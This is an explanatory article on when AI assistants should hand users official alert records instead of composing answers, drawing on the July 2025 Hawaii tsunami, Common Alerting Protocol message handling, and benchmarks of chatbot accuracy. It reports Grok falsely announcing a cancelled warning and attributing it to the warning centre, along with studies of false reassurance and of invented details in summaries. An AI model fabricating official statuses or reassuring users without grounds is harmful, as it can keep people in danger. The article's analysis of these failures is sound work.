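# When AI assistants should hand users over to official data feeds

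## The choice between composing an answer and handing over the official record

A generative assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, uses a large language model to compose answers in ordinary language. People often ask these assistants for facts that a public body has a duty to issue, such as whether a storm warning covers a town, what last month's unemployment rate was, or who qualifies for a housing benefit. The assistant can write the answer itself (a free-text answer), or it can give the user the official record or a way to reach it (a hand-off). In a well-documented case, during a tsunami warning in Hawaii in July 2025, assistants gave wrong free-text answers while the official record was public and correct.

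### The Hawaii tsunami warning of 29 July 2025

At 1.25pm Hawaii time an earthquake struck off Kamchatka, in Russia's far east. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Honolulu, part of the US National Weather Service, first put the earthquake's magnitude at 8.0 and later at 8.8. The center's message log (2025) gives the official sequence for Hawaii, and Grok's version differs from it at one point.

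| Hawaii time | Official status |
|---|---|
| 1.33pm | The center issues a tsunami watch while it investigates |
| 2.43pm | The center issues a tsunami warning; it expects the first wave at 7.17pm |
| 3.23pm | No message (Grok's time for a cancellation that had not happened) |
| 3.51pm | The warning continues |
| 8.00pm | The warning continues; waves are reaching the islands |
| 10.38pm | The center downgrades the warning to an advisory |
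| 8.58am, 30 July | The advisory ends |

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. That evening it repeatedly and wrongly told users that the warning was over. One reply put the cancellation at 3.23pm, attributed it to the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center and added that Hawaii was safe, according to *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, a report by the news site SFGATE reprinted in The Star. Four minutes after posting this, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings were active for Hawaii and parts of Alaska. Grok could therefore probably access the right information, but whether users received it depended on which reply they got. X did not answer SFGATE's request for comment, so the origin of the 3.23pm time remains unexplained. The tsunami did no major damage, which was lucky for anyone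 who had relied on the false reply.

Users also complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above some search results. One critic called the text "dangerously wrong" but had forced the overview to appear by adding "+ai" to the search, so the complaint is weak evidence about what ordinary searchers saw. A Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, replied that Search updates automatically from fresh web content and that it now showed a dedicated alert feature to people searching the topic. The alert feature is close to a hand-off because it shows users an official status where a composed summary might otherwise appear.

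### Where an assistant's answer comes from

A language model is a program that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It computes how probable each possible next piece is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts an enormous body of text, the training data. Further training makes it an assistant that responds to questions. This procedure does not include looking up facts, and the training data stops at a cut-off date. A model with a cut-off in June 2025 could explain tsunamis well on 29 July but had no information about that day's earthquake. It could still produce a fluent sentence about a cancelled warning, because its training data contained many such sentences.

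Developers have two main ways of supplying a model with newer facts. In retrieval, software searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, alongside the question. The model still predicts one word after another, but it can now draw on the new text. In a tool call, the model sends a structured request to outside software, which runs it and returns the result. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tests a small example of such a tool, a weather-preparedness system called Stormwise. An assistant reaches it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data. The request names a place, which Stormwise converts to coordinates. It then fetches the current weather and any active National Weather Service alerts for that point. A Claude model turns these into guidance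 with fixed parts, including a main concern, a severity and a list of steps.

The alerts come from a structured feed, a regularly updated, machine-readable source whose records have fixed, named fields. The fields include event, severity, urgency, affected area and headline (the Common Alerting Protocol standardises such fields for emergencies), so a program can read the severity without interpreting a paragraph. But even a hobbyist can publish a structured feed, so the format doesn't show that a source is authoritative. An authoritative source is the body with the legal or recognised duty to issue a given kind of information, usually for a particular territory. On the same afternoon, a second federal centre, the National Tsunami Warning Center in Palmer, Alaska, was also issuing tsunami messages. Its *Public Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) refers Pacific coastal residents outside California,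 Oregon, Washington, British Columbia and Alaska to the Honolulu centre. An assistant that fetched the Palmer message for someone in Waikiki would have had a genuine official record from the wrong office.

### Five possible responses

Suppose someone on Oahu had asked at 3.30pm whether the tsunami warning was still in force, meaning that it had not expired or been replaced or cancelled. An assistant could respond in five ways, each leaving less of the wording to the model than the one before.

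An assistant answering from memory has no information about current alerts, so it may assume what is true on most days, that there is no warning. Fadurudeen tested a similar situation by replaying 69 cases built from real US weather alerts. When the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw the current weather but not the alerts, 26 of its 69 replies (37.7%) described calm conditions or no immediate threat. This is false reassurance, which means telling a user that there is no alert or danger while an official alert is in force. None of the replies explicitly denied that an alert existed, but a calm description is harder for a user to recognize as wrong than an outright denial. The set contained no real tsunami alerts, but tsunamis should be harder, if anything, because the weather in Honolulu gives no sign of an earthquake off Russia.

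AI Overviews answer from web pages, which gives the model current text. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* describes two ways this can fail: the search may return a bad page, and the model then writes an original answer instead of repeating what the page contains. A third problem is that a page can become outdated when a warning changes quickly. An article from 2pm on 29 July that reported a tsunami watch was accurate when written but wrong 43 minutes later. A page about another coast or an earlier tsunami can also match the search words just as well.

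*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that an analysis by the start-up Oumi for the New York Times found AI Overviews accurate about 90% of the time. That figure averages over all kinds of searches, so it does not give the error rate for a status that changed three times in nine hours. Later corrections do not repair much either. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, argues that in an emergency a correction that arrives eventually is effectively no correction, and wants platforms to place official alerts at the top of relevant searches.

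The assistant could instead fetch the official record and paraphrase it, which removes much of the risk. When Fadurudeen gave the model the alerts and changed nothing else, false reassurance fell from 26 cases to none. The percentages are rough, because the cases came from four days in October and a single rater, who had also built the system, labelled all the replies, but the drop is large enough to remain meaningful despite considerable imprecision. The same set-up still made the opposite error, assigning some level of severity to 28 of 32 quiet cases with no alert, nearly always "minor". The production version of Stormwise, which had fuller instructions, assigned no severity to any of the quiet cases, but 3 of its 66 replies to real alerts downplayed the alert and 4 addressed some other hazard.

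A paraphrase of the tsunami messages could mislead in several ways. At 3.51pm the only wave measurements in the record were 0.28 and 0.90 metres, both from deep-ocean sensors, and the message included a note that such readings are generally much smaller than those at the coast. A summary that left out the note would have sounded reassuring. The later reading of 1.74 metres at Kahului, on Maui, is the height above normal sea level, so a reader who took it for the height from trough to crest would have underestimated the wave.

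The word "downgraded" was even riskier. At 10.51pm the Honolulu Department of Emergency Management's *10:45 PM UPDATE* (2025) allowed evacuees on Oahu to go home. On neighbouring Kauai, the Kauai Emergency Management Agency's *10:50 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning Downgraded* (2025) told evacuees not to return yet because the county was still checking the coast. The agency gave the all-clear in *11:15 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning downgraded* (2025). For the 25 minutes between the two Kauai notices, "the warning has been downgraded, so you can go home" was a fair paraphrase on Oahu but contradicted an official instruction on Kauai.

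Paraphrasing the official record can still be useful. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave things out. Most people would also need help with a bulletin that gives wave periods in minutes and gauge times in Greenwich time.

In a relay, the assistant shows the record's own values unchanged inside the conversation. At 3.30pm it would have shown a tsunami warning for the State of Hawaii, in effect from 2.43pm, with the first wave expected at 7.17pm. The model cannot reword the fact, so any remaining error comes from choosing the wrong record. A copy from 2.40pm would still have shown a watch. A test message can also look exactly like a real one. Fadurudeen's first dataset contained ten tsunami warnings, all of them tests that the software had taken in without checking the field that marked them as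 such.

Relaying an official warning exactly can also leave the user's real question unanswered. The Honolulu centre addressed its warning to emergency managers. The warning covered the coastlines of all the islands and included no evacuation zones, but most people wanted to know whether they had to leave. *Hawaiʻi Tsunami Panic* (Angarone, 2026) reports that Honolulu's own review found 92% of the vehicle traffic on Oahu during the evacuation jam was unnecessary. City maps showed one zone for ordinary tsunamis and a larger one for extreme events, and many people could not tell which applied. Others could have gone upstairs in a tall building instead.

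The last option is a redirect, which sends the user to the official page, app or telephone line. The model writes almost nothing, so the user depends on the destination working and being accurate. On 29 July, heavy traffic brought down the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's website, making its evacuation maps unavailable at a critical early stage, according to Brestovansky's *Tsunami brings down HIEMA website* (2025). Government Technology's *Hawaii Plans Improvements to Tsunami Response Protocol* adds that some city map sites also crashed. The agency's spokesman asked people to stay off the site during an emergency unless they needed it for safety, and an assistant that sends every curious user there would work against that request. Official pages can also be out of date. During a tsunami threat in March 2020, the federal site tsunami.gov showed outdated and inaccurate information and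 at times stopped working, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *NOAA tsunami website faltered Tuesday while Hawaii faced a potential threat* (2020).

### Abstention and disclaimers

Abstention means declining to answer, with or without pointing to another source. It overlaps with a redirect when the assistant names the official page for the user's own location. An assistant that says it cannot provide live information, or tells the user to follow local authorities, avoids making a false statement but leaves the user no better informed. In Fadurudeen's replay, the bare model was asked only how to prepare in a given place, and in every alert case it asked what the user was preparing for. These replies gave no false reassurance, but they also didn't help the user.

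A disclaimer is weaker still, because it leaves the composed answer in place. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) describes a larger notice, which Google was testing in November 2025, that advised readers to double-check important information. Readers who saw such a notice under a sentence declaring Hawaii safe would still have had to find the real status themselves.

Instructing a model to disclose what information it lacks does not reliably help either. Fadurudeen instructed the model without alerts to disclose that it had no access to them and to point to official sources. It disclosed this in 12 of 69 replies, while 31 (44.9%) still gave false reassurance, a higher share than without the instruction, though the difference is well within chance. An earlier benchmark, *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), found that a similar instruction cut false claims of success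 from 22.8% to 9.3%. The tools in that benchmark failed visibly, whereas in the weather replay the alerts never arrived and there was no error message. This may be why the instruction did so little, although Fadurudeen does not claim to have explained the difference.

### Which requests call for a hand-off

Google's own documents differ on which properties of a request should lead an assistant to relay or redirect instead of composing an answer. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), published in March, noted that overviews might not appear on topics where up-to-the-minute accuracy is critical. That rule depends on how quickly the facts change, and it determines whether the model writes anything at all. The May version, *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025), omits that sentence but keeps the earlier promise of "an even higher bar" for the sources behind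 answers on high-stakes subjects. That promise restricts the model's sources but still lets it write an answer. The omission does not prove that the product changed. But a rule about sources would not, on its own, have stopped a model from reporting a cancellation that had not happened and attributing it to the right agency.

The choice between composing an answer and handing over the official record depends on more than how quickly the information changes. Someone in Honolulu who asked that afternoon why a tsunami puts every shore of an island at risk wanted an explanation. A composed answer would have served them better than a bulletin, and sending them to a struggling government website would have been over-deferral. Someone who asked whether the warning was in force needed the record, because one body was responsible for announcing the warning's status, that status could change within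 the hour, and an error could keep a person on the beach. Someone on the twelfth floor of a Waikiki hotel who asked whether to leave needed the record, the county's evacuation advice and a sentence or two connecting them.

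## How an official warning is encoded and updated

Alerting authorities in much of the world publish warnings in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), a format that gives every warning the same labelled fields. If the situation changes, the authority leaves the old message unchanged and sends a new one that refers to it. Whether a warning is in force therefore depends on a series of messages, so a program that reads only one of them can get the status wrong even if it reads that message correctly.

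CAP grew out of a November 2000 US government report that called for a single standard way to collect and pass on hazard warnings of every kind. More than 130 emergency managers and technical experts began designing it in 2001, and field trials in Virginia and California followed, according to *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), the standard published by the non-profit standards body OASIS. OASIS adopted version 1.0 in 2004 and version 1.2 in July 2010. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, has also adopted CAP. In *Report of the 2025 CAP Implementation Workshop and Training*, Eliot Christian, the workshop's chair, describes a server that collects alerts from more than 200 feeds, with about 300,000 updates a day.

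### The parts of a message

The outermost block, called alert, identifies the message and its purpose. It usually contains one or more info blocks, which describe the hazard, and each info block can contain area blocks, which mark where the description applies. These fields matter most for deciding what to tell a user.

| Block | Field | What it holds | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| alert | identifier | The sender's unique label for the message | Any text without spaces or commas |
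| alert | sender | A globally unique name for the originator | Text, often an internet domain name |
| alert | sent | When the message originated | Date, time and offset from universal time |
| alert | status | How recipients should treat it | Actual, Exercise, System, Test, Draft |
| alert | msgType | What the message does | Alert, Update, Cancel, Ack (receipt), Error (rejection) |
| alert | scope | Who may receive it | Public, Restricted, Private |
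| alert | references | The earlier messages it acts on | Sender, identifier and sent time of each |
| info | event | The kind of hazard | Free text |
| info | responseType | The recommended action | Shelter, Evacuate, Prepare, Execute (a prearranged plan), Avoid, Monitor, Assess, AllClear, None |
| info | urgency | How soon people must act | Immediate, Expected, Future, Past, Unknown |
| info | severity | How bad the hazard is | Extreme, Severe, Moderate, Minor, Unknown |
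| info | certainty | How sure the authority is | Observed, Likely, Possible, Unlikely, Unknown |
| info | onset | When the hazard should begin | Date and time (optional) |
| info | expires | When the information runs out | Date and time (optional) |
| info | instruction | What people should do | Free text (optional) |
| area | polygon | The boundary of the affected area | At least four pairs of latitude and longitude, ending where they began |

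Immediate urgency means that people should act at once, and Expected urgency means that they should act within the hour. Extreme severity means an extraordinary threat to life or property, Severe means a significant threat, Moderate means a possible threat, and Minor means little or no known threat. Observed means that the event has happened or is under way.

OASIS defines Likely as a probability above about 50%, and Possible as about 50% or less. *Anatomy of a CAP Alert Message*, a summary sheet from the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, counts exactly 50% as Likely, but this difference will rarely matter. In the US, the choice between Likely and Possible can determine whether an imminent-threat warning goes to every phone in an area, because urgency, severity and certainty must each have one of their top two values. About 0.1% of alerts meet that requirement, according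 to *Common Policies and Practices (Version 0.3)*, a guide to the working practices of seven alert services, including Google's and the Red Cross's. Likely covers both a 55% and a 95% chance of flooding, so an assistant that turns the word back into a number is guessing.

### One flood warning in three messages

Suppose a county flood office gets high readings from a river gauge. At 9.00am it warns people along the river. At 12.30pm the readings are higher, so it extends the warning area north and tells people to leave. At 4.40pm an engineer finds that the gauge has jammed and the river is normal, and the office cancels the warning.

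| Field | 9.00am | 12.30pm | 4.40pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| identifier | FL-101 | FL-102 | FL-103 |
| status and scope | Actual, Public | Actual, Public | Actual, Public |
| msgType | Alert | Update | Cancel |
| references | none | FL-101 | FL-102 |
| event | Flood Warning | Flood Warning | no info block |
| responseType | Avoid | Evacuate | |
| urgency | Expected | Immediate | |
| severity | Severe | Severe | |
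| certainty | Likely | Likely | |
| onset | 11.00am | 2.00pm | |
| expires | 6.00pm | 10.00pm | |
| instruction | Keep away from the river | Go to the high school on Hill Road | |
| polygon (latitudes) | 40.00 to 40.10 | 40.00 to 40.15 | |

The references entry in the second message would be `county-flood-office,FL-101,2026-05-12T09:00:00-05:00`, which gives the sender, identifier and sending time of the first message. The `-05:00` means five hours behind universal time. A program can follow this reference and check it. When Grok told users in July 2025 that the Hawaii tsunami warning was over, no cancellation had been issued, so there was no such reference to check.

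An update replaces the earlier message entirely, so FL-102 has to cover the original riverside area as well as the new strip to the north. If the office had drawn only the strip, the people nearest the river would have lost their warning just as the forecast got worse.

The office uses Cancel because the warning was a mistake. For a flood that has passed, *Common Policies and Practices (Version 0.3)* recommends an Update with the response type AllClear. But practice varies, and the US National Weather Service expects its forecasters to update or cancel alerts routinely. A Cancel alone therefore doesn't establish that the warning was a false alarm, and an assistant that finds one should not tell the user that it was.

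### Deciding what is in force at one place and time

The county's feed also contains three older messages, each covering the whole county. A flood watch from the day before expired at 6.00am. A flood warning sent at 8.30am has the status Test. A message from 8.45am has the scope Restricted and tells rescue crews to prepare for an evacuation. A parent now asks about a primary school at latitude 40.12, which is inside the enlarged area but outside the original one. A program can work out the answer as follows.

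1. Collect the recent messages, and keep only those with the status Actual and the scope Public. Drop receipts and error notices.
2. For every Update and Cancel that remains, strike out the messages in its references field. A message stays struck out whatever happens later. Then set the Cancels aside, since they contain no warning of their own.
3. In each surviving message, go through the info blocks one by one. Drop any block that has not yet taken effect, has expired or has the response type AllClear.
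4. Keep the blocks whose area contains the user's location.

Any alerts that remain are in force at that place. If none remain, the feed has no current public alert for it, although another authority may have issued one elsewhere.

| Check skipped | Place and time | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | School, 9.15am | A flood warning is in force | No alert |
| Scope | School, 9.15am | Prepare for an evacuation | No alert |
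| Updates | School, 1.00pm | No alert, because FL-101 stops short of the school | Evacuate |
| Cancellations | School, 5.00pm | Evacuate | No alert |
| Expiry | School, 9.15am | A flood watch is in force | No alert |
| Location | Farm at latitude 40.30, 1.00pm | Evacuate | No alert |

Five of these errors are false alarms, but the missed update is false reassurance that would keep children in a building the office wanted empty. A program that reads the update but does not remove the original gives people by the river two instructions at once, to keep away from the water and to go to the high school.

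The order of the steps matters. If the program applied references before checking status, a test cancellation could delete a live warning. If it tested location before applying references, it would discard FL-103, which has no area, and keep showing the parent the instruction to evacuate until 10.00pm. OASIS allows a cancellation to consist of the alert block alone, while *Common Policies and Practices (Version 0.3)* requires every update and cancellation to repeat the area. A program that applies references before testing location works with either. Applying references before discarding expired messages also handles updates that shorten a warning. If an update had brought the end forward to 3.00pm, a program that discarded expired messages first would lose the update at 3.00pm and show FL-101 again until 6.00pm.

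The cancellation, FL-103, refers only to the update, FL-102, and at 4.40pm the original warning, FL-101, is still more than an hour from expiring. A program must not treat FL-101 as active again, because the office has withdrawn the forecast behind both warnings. OASIS's *Example Practices* (2013) advises issuers to list every earlier message about the event that has not expired, but a program can't count on them to do so.

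Software can also misread times. A server that runs on universal time and ignores the `-05:00` would read 10.00pm as 5.00pm local time and drop the evacuation notice five hours early. The start of a warning is also easy to confuse with the start of the flood. FL-101 takes effect at 9.00am, two hours before the onset, to give people advance notice. If a message has no separate effective time, OASIS tells software to use the sending time. But *Common Policies and Practices (Version 0.3)* gives the onset priority over the sending time when it describes how services may choose a start. A service that followed that order literally could hide a warning until the hazard arrived.

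### What the standard leaves open

The expiry time is optional, and if it is missing, each recipient decides when the message lapses. If FL-102 had lacked one and the office had forgotten to cancel it, one app might have dropped the evacuation notice at midnight while another still showed it the next morning. Google's alert service requires an expiry time in every alert. OASIS suggests setting it a little after the next planned update, so an office that reports every 30 minutes would set the expiry at least 45 minutes ahead.

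Even a stated expiry time is easy to misread, because it marks when the information expires, and the hazard may last much longer. The National Weather Service's *NWS Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) User Training* (2023) gives the example of a flood watch that expired at 1.15am on 14 September 2023, although the service expected the flood risk to last until 8.00am on 17 September. An assistant that labelled the expiry time "ends" would have been wrong by more than three days. The service puts the expected end of the event in an extra field, eventEndingTime, and in OASIS's *NWS items for CAP-SC*, Weather Service staff asked the committee responsible for CAP to add an official one. Tsunami alerts lack even the extra field, because they last until further notice.

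This exposes a weakness in the four-step procedure. If the newest message about a three-day flood watch expired ten minutes ago and nothing has replaced it, the procedure returns no alert, even though a late forecaster or a delayed feed is more likely than an early end to the watch. An assistant would do better to say that it cannot confirm the current status.

One message can also contain several info blocks, and software that reads only the first may show the wrong one. Canada's weather service puts English and French in separate blocks. It also splits a message when a threat has passed in one part of an area but continues in another, with AllClear in the first block and a new expiry time in the second. Software that reads only the first block would show an all-clear to people still in danger. Google recommends a block for each language, while Alert-Hub.Org discourages this because many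 devices process only one block. A block with no language label counts as US English, even if its text is in Spanish.

The words people need most are free text. The code "Evacuate" means only that people should relocate as described in the instruction, so in the flood example it could trigger a siren but could not direct anyone to Hill Road. Issuers may also leave the instruction out. Event names are free text too, so software has difficulty recognizing when two offices are describing the same kind of hazard. OASIS has published a list of 224 standard event terms, and Google and Alert-Hub.Org have settled on 49 of them with suggested wording in 33 languages, but the matching code remains optional.

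An authority can set urgency, severity or certainty to Unknown. Some software treats unknown severity as not severe, an error that OASIS warns against. Google and Alert-Hub.Org reject alerts that contain this value. That prevents the misreading, but a genuine alert from a hurried official may never appear on those services.

### From the issuing office to the phone

In the US, the county's warning would go through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS). The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs IPAWS, which the Department of Homeland Security created in 2006 after alerts were poorly used before Hurricane Katrina. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2025) describes how an alert reaches the public. FEMA first authorizes the county as a sender. The county writes its alert in approved software. IPAWS then authenticates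 the sender, checks that the message is valid CAP, and passes the alert to broadcasters, mobile networks, weather radio and internet services at the same time. Cell towers transmit it to every compatible phone within range in the target area, and nobody has to sign up. An internet company can read the public alerts from an IPAWS feed after signing an agreement with FEMA.

Weather warnings take a second route, the National Weather Service's own free interface, which carries all its alerts. Since 20 July 2023 the service has sent IPAWS only the messages meant to set off phones. According to its training slides, using the IPAWS copies for anything else may lead to duplicate and missed alerts. In those copies an update sometimes has the type Alert, as if it were new, and the references field contains at most one earlier message. Yet the service still describes IPAWS on one of its web pages as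 an excellent primary or backup source for its alerts. A developer who followed that page would miss most weather alerts without seeing an error.

The National Weather Service's feed generally omits alerts that other public safety agencies send to IPAWS, as one of the service's officials explains in *CAP Summary 102623* (2023). A county's evacuation order might therefore be in the IPAWS feed and the forecast behind it in the weather service's feed. An assistant needs both feeds to answer questions about the order and the forecast.

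The National Weather Service's interface handles many of the steps for determining whether an alert is in force. A program can send a latitude and longitude and get back the active alerts for that point. The direct feed includes test messages, so the program still has to check each message's status. Searches by area can be unreliable. Tornado and flash flood warnings follow counties and polygons, while larger-scale alerts follow forecast zones, and the service's *NWS Geolocation* cautions that a query can miss some or all alerts.

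The records may have been converted from another format. As of 2023, the service still wrote its alerts as teletype-style bulletins for human readers, and software then parsed the bulletins and rebuilt them as CAP. Because of IPAWS limits, the service sometimes had to split one alert into several messages, which users had to piece together. It planned to replace both practices.

Speed depends on how a program gets the alerts. Satellite and internet services that push alerts out usually deliver them within 45 seconds of creation, according to the National Weather Service's *About NWS CAP*. A program that polls the interface gets new alerts only when it checks, and some check every 15 minutes, a long delay during a tornado. The Weather Service recommends polling no more than once every 30 seconds. Cell networks can also delay alerts. Soraya Sutherlin, who leads a regional alert system in the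 Los Angeles area, told the workshop that during the January 2025 wildfires there, cell tower outages held up messages that the network then transmitted as much as two weeks late, and that mistaken evacuation alerts reached 10 million people.

Outside the US, and for services that cover many countries, the usual source is an alert hub, which gathers CAP feeds and republishes them. The WMO and the Red Cross each have one. Hubs pass on every valid alert unchanged, including those marked Test, Exercise, Restricted or Private, so whoever uses the hub has to carry out the first step of the procedure. Hubs also publish an index with short summaries, but *Common Policies and Practices (Version 0.3)* strongly cautions against using these in place of the full alert. Some downstream services add filters. The Swiss weather company meteoblue drops any alert with a polygon larger than 10,000 square kilometres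 as a probable error, which would also remove a correct warning for a very large area.

Even so, coverage is patchy. Karl Gutbrod, a co-founder of meteoblue, told the workshop that inconsistent implementations and incomplete national feeds limit what CAP achieves. According to *Report of the 2025 CAP Implementation Workshop and Training*, some providers block automated access to their alerts, and a third of the world's population has no early warning system. Where either is true, an empty result from a hub is very weak evidence that there is no danger.

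### AI assistants as carriers of alerts

In *Voluntary public alerting is on the rise*, Christian proposes adding AI assistants to this chain. He argues that people who stream television miss the warnings that interrupt broadcasts, and that other services could fill the gap. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could receive official alerts continuously and show them to users in or near the affected area, either unprompted or when someone asks about current conditions. He limits the proposal to the small share of alerts serious enough for a siren. The assistant would get the alert from an authoritative source, determine whether the user is in the area and deliver the text without substantive change, leaving the decision to warn with the authority.

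The proposal would spare an AI company from needing an agreement with every national authority, because the hubs already collect the alerts, which are free to reuse with attribution. Christian is an interested party, since Alert-Hub.Org runs the WMO's hub, and he cites no assistant that already works this way. The 2025 workshop had no session on the idea. Its discussion of AI was mostly about authorities using software to draft alerts, select channels and update messages. Ahmed Lyahou of Intersec, who presented that work, stressed that people must still validate the results.

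Christian's three steps don't fully cover assistants. A siren or phone has to act once, when the message arrives, but an assistant may get the question at any moment, including 5.00pm, 20 minutes after FL-103 cancelled the flood warning. It must therefore also apply references and check expiry each time. Christian calls for continuous updating, which is close to this, but doesn't describe how to do it.

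Location is harder too, because an assistant needs an address or the phone's precise position to answer a question about one building. The school in the flood example was only about two kilometres outside the original boundary, and an assistant that knew only the parent's town could not have told whether the 9.00am warning applied there. Christian writes that a coarse location is often enough, and it probably is for showing a warning to people in or near an area. *Common Policies and Practices (Version 0.3)* recommends that services use precise positions only if the user has opted in.

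## What free-text answers do to official information

Christian wants assistants to deliver an alert's text without substantive change. But an assistant usually puts official information in its own words, which can change the facts. It may alter a value, drop a condition or deadline, merge two records, use an old version or add a claim that the source doesn't support. It may also get every fact right but make the most important one hard to find.

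### One notice and its summary

Suppose that Northmoor Council pays a grant towards winter heating bills. In September 2026 it published version 2 of its notice, with a deadline of 28 February. On 2 November it published version 3, which moved the deadline forward to 15 January. The council also has a separate boiler repair grant for homeowners. In December a resident asks an assistant about help with heating costs and gets this answer:

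> Northmoor's Home Heating Grant pays £240 towards your winter bills. You can get it if your household income is under about £20,000 and someone at home is 66 or over, or under 5. It can also cover up to £600 of boiler repairs. You need to apply by 28 February with a recent heating bill, and the money usually arrives within two weeks. In the meantime, bleeding your radiators and closing the curtains at dusk will help. If you had the grant last winter, you will need to apply again.

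| Field | Official notice, version 3 | Summary | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reapplying | Last year's recipients must apply again (first line) | Same rule, in the last line | Key fact buried |
| Amount | £240 per household | £240 | None |
| Income limit | Below £21,000 a year | Under about £20,000 | Value changed |
| Age rule | Someone aged 66 or over, or under 5 | Same | None |
| Exclusion | Homes where the rent includes heating | Missing | Condition dropped |
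| Boiler repairs | Not in this notice; homeowners have a separate grant | Up to £600 | Two records merged |
| Deadline | 15 January | 28 February | Old version used |
| Payment time | Not stated | Usually within two weeks | Unsupported claim added |

A household with an income of £20,600 qualifies but might conclude that it doesn't. A tenant whose rent includes heating would apply in vain, and a tenant with a broken boiler might order a repair that only homeowners can claim for. Anyone who applies in February is too late. A pensioner who had the grant last winter may stop reading at the part about radiators and miss the last line, but a test that checked the answer one claim at a time would find nothing wrong with that line.

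The income limit and the deadline are both wrong, probably for different reasons, but the reader can't tell the two kinds of error apart. The deadline matches version 2 of the notice, so the assistant most likely copied it correctly from an old page. No version gave a limit of £20,000, so the assistant probably rounded the limit while writing.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found similar errors when it put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that chatbots sometimes presented old figures as current. Several also gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations, omitting a condition that official pages often state only in a heading.

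A wrong value can also come from the user. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes how the consumer group Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an Isa, a tax-free savings account. The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT didn't notice the error, and its advice could have led the user to break the tax authority's rules.

### Answers from memory

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a London research organisation, tested how well models answer questions about UK government services without looking anything up (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, 2026). The team used a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to turn 2,781 pages from the government's website, GOV.UK, into 22,066 pairs of questions and reference answers. Each question was written as if by a person with a particular age, education, income and home region, in a style modelled on online forum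 posts. The team put 7,355 of the questions to seven models and a sample of 500 to four others from OpenAI's ChatGPT range.

The marking had four steps:

1. A small classifier picked out abstentions and removed them.
2. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each remaining answer into single claims. "Apply by 15 January with a heating bill" would become two.
3. The same model compared each claim with the reference answer and marked it as supported or not.
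4. The team combined two fractions into a score between 0 and 1. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that have support. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, with a maximum of 1.

The score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose the reference answer about the heating grant contains 8 facts, and an assistant makes 12 claims, 9 of them supported. Precision is 9/12, or 0.75. Recall is 9/8, which the cap reduces to 1. The score is 2 × 0.75 × 1 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.86.

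Across the 11 models, mean scores ranged from about 0.75 to 0.87 when the models had no example answers to imitate.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Abstentions | Surplus claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.38% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.16% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.20% | 14.2 |
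| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.37% | 5.7 |

ChatGPT 5.2 had a mean score of 0.81 but a median of 0.96, so at least half of its answers were nearly perfect by this measure, and a minority of very poor ones pulled the average down. In one respect, this is worse for users than errors spread evenly across all answers, because the good answers give people a reason to trust the bad ones.

The models almost never declined to answer. Kimi K2 abstained most often, at 1.37%, the only rate clearly above the classifier's error rate of about 0.7%. The models also wrote far more than the reference answers contained, averaging 5 to 17 surplus claims per answer. Asking for brevity may not help. When Majithia and colleagues gave the models three short sample answers to imitate, six of them made fewer claims, but five of those six scored lower than before.

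Surplus claims may be true, because the reference answer might omit something that is on GOV.UK. The marker, Llama 3.1 8B, seems to have accepted many of them. An answer with Claude 4.5 Haiku's average score must have support for at least 77% of its claims. If the reference contained 12 facts, an answer with the average surplus would make about 29 claims, and the marker would have accepted at least 22 of them. Either the answers broke the same facts into smaller pieces, or the marker accepted claims that the reference didn't contain. The team compared the marker's verdicts with human ones on a sample and reports strong agreement, but doesn't give the rate.

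The score is also poor at detecting dropped conditions, because recall counts supported claims even when they repeat the same facts. In the heating example, all nine supported claims could concern the amount, the income limit and the age rule. The answer would then omit the deadline and still score 0.86, close to the best average in the study.

The reference answers are another weakness. Qwen wrote all of them, and three people checked a sample of 100 pairs. If Qwen left out a condition from the GOV.UK page, an assistant that also left it out would get full marks. Majithia and colleagues also adjusted Qwen's instructions so that it would not defer unnecessarily to other authorities. This makes sense for a test of factual knowledge, but it means the benchmark can't show when handing the user over would have been better.

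Finally, the models had no live retrieval, while assistants today often search the web before answering. The results therefore reflect what the models learned about GOV.UK in training, and any page that changed after a model's training would count against it. They are weaker evidence of how a model answers when given the right page.

The UK Health Security Agency's test better shows how much scores change when models have to write their own answers. In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) built 8,090 multiple-choice questions from 687 public health documents, each with one right answer and six wrong ones. They then asked 760 of the questions again without the options. GPT-4.5's score fell from 93% on multiple choice to 59% on free-form answers. The best free-form score, from OpenAI's o1, was 74%.

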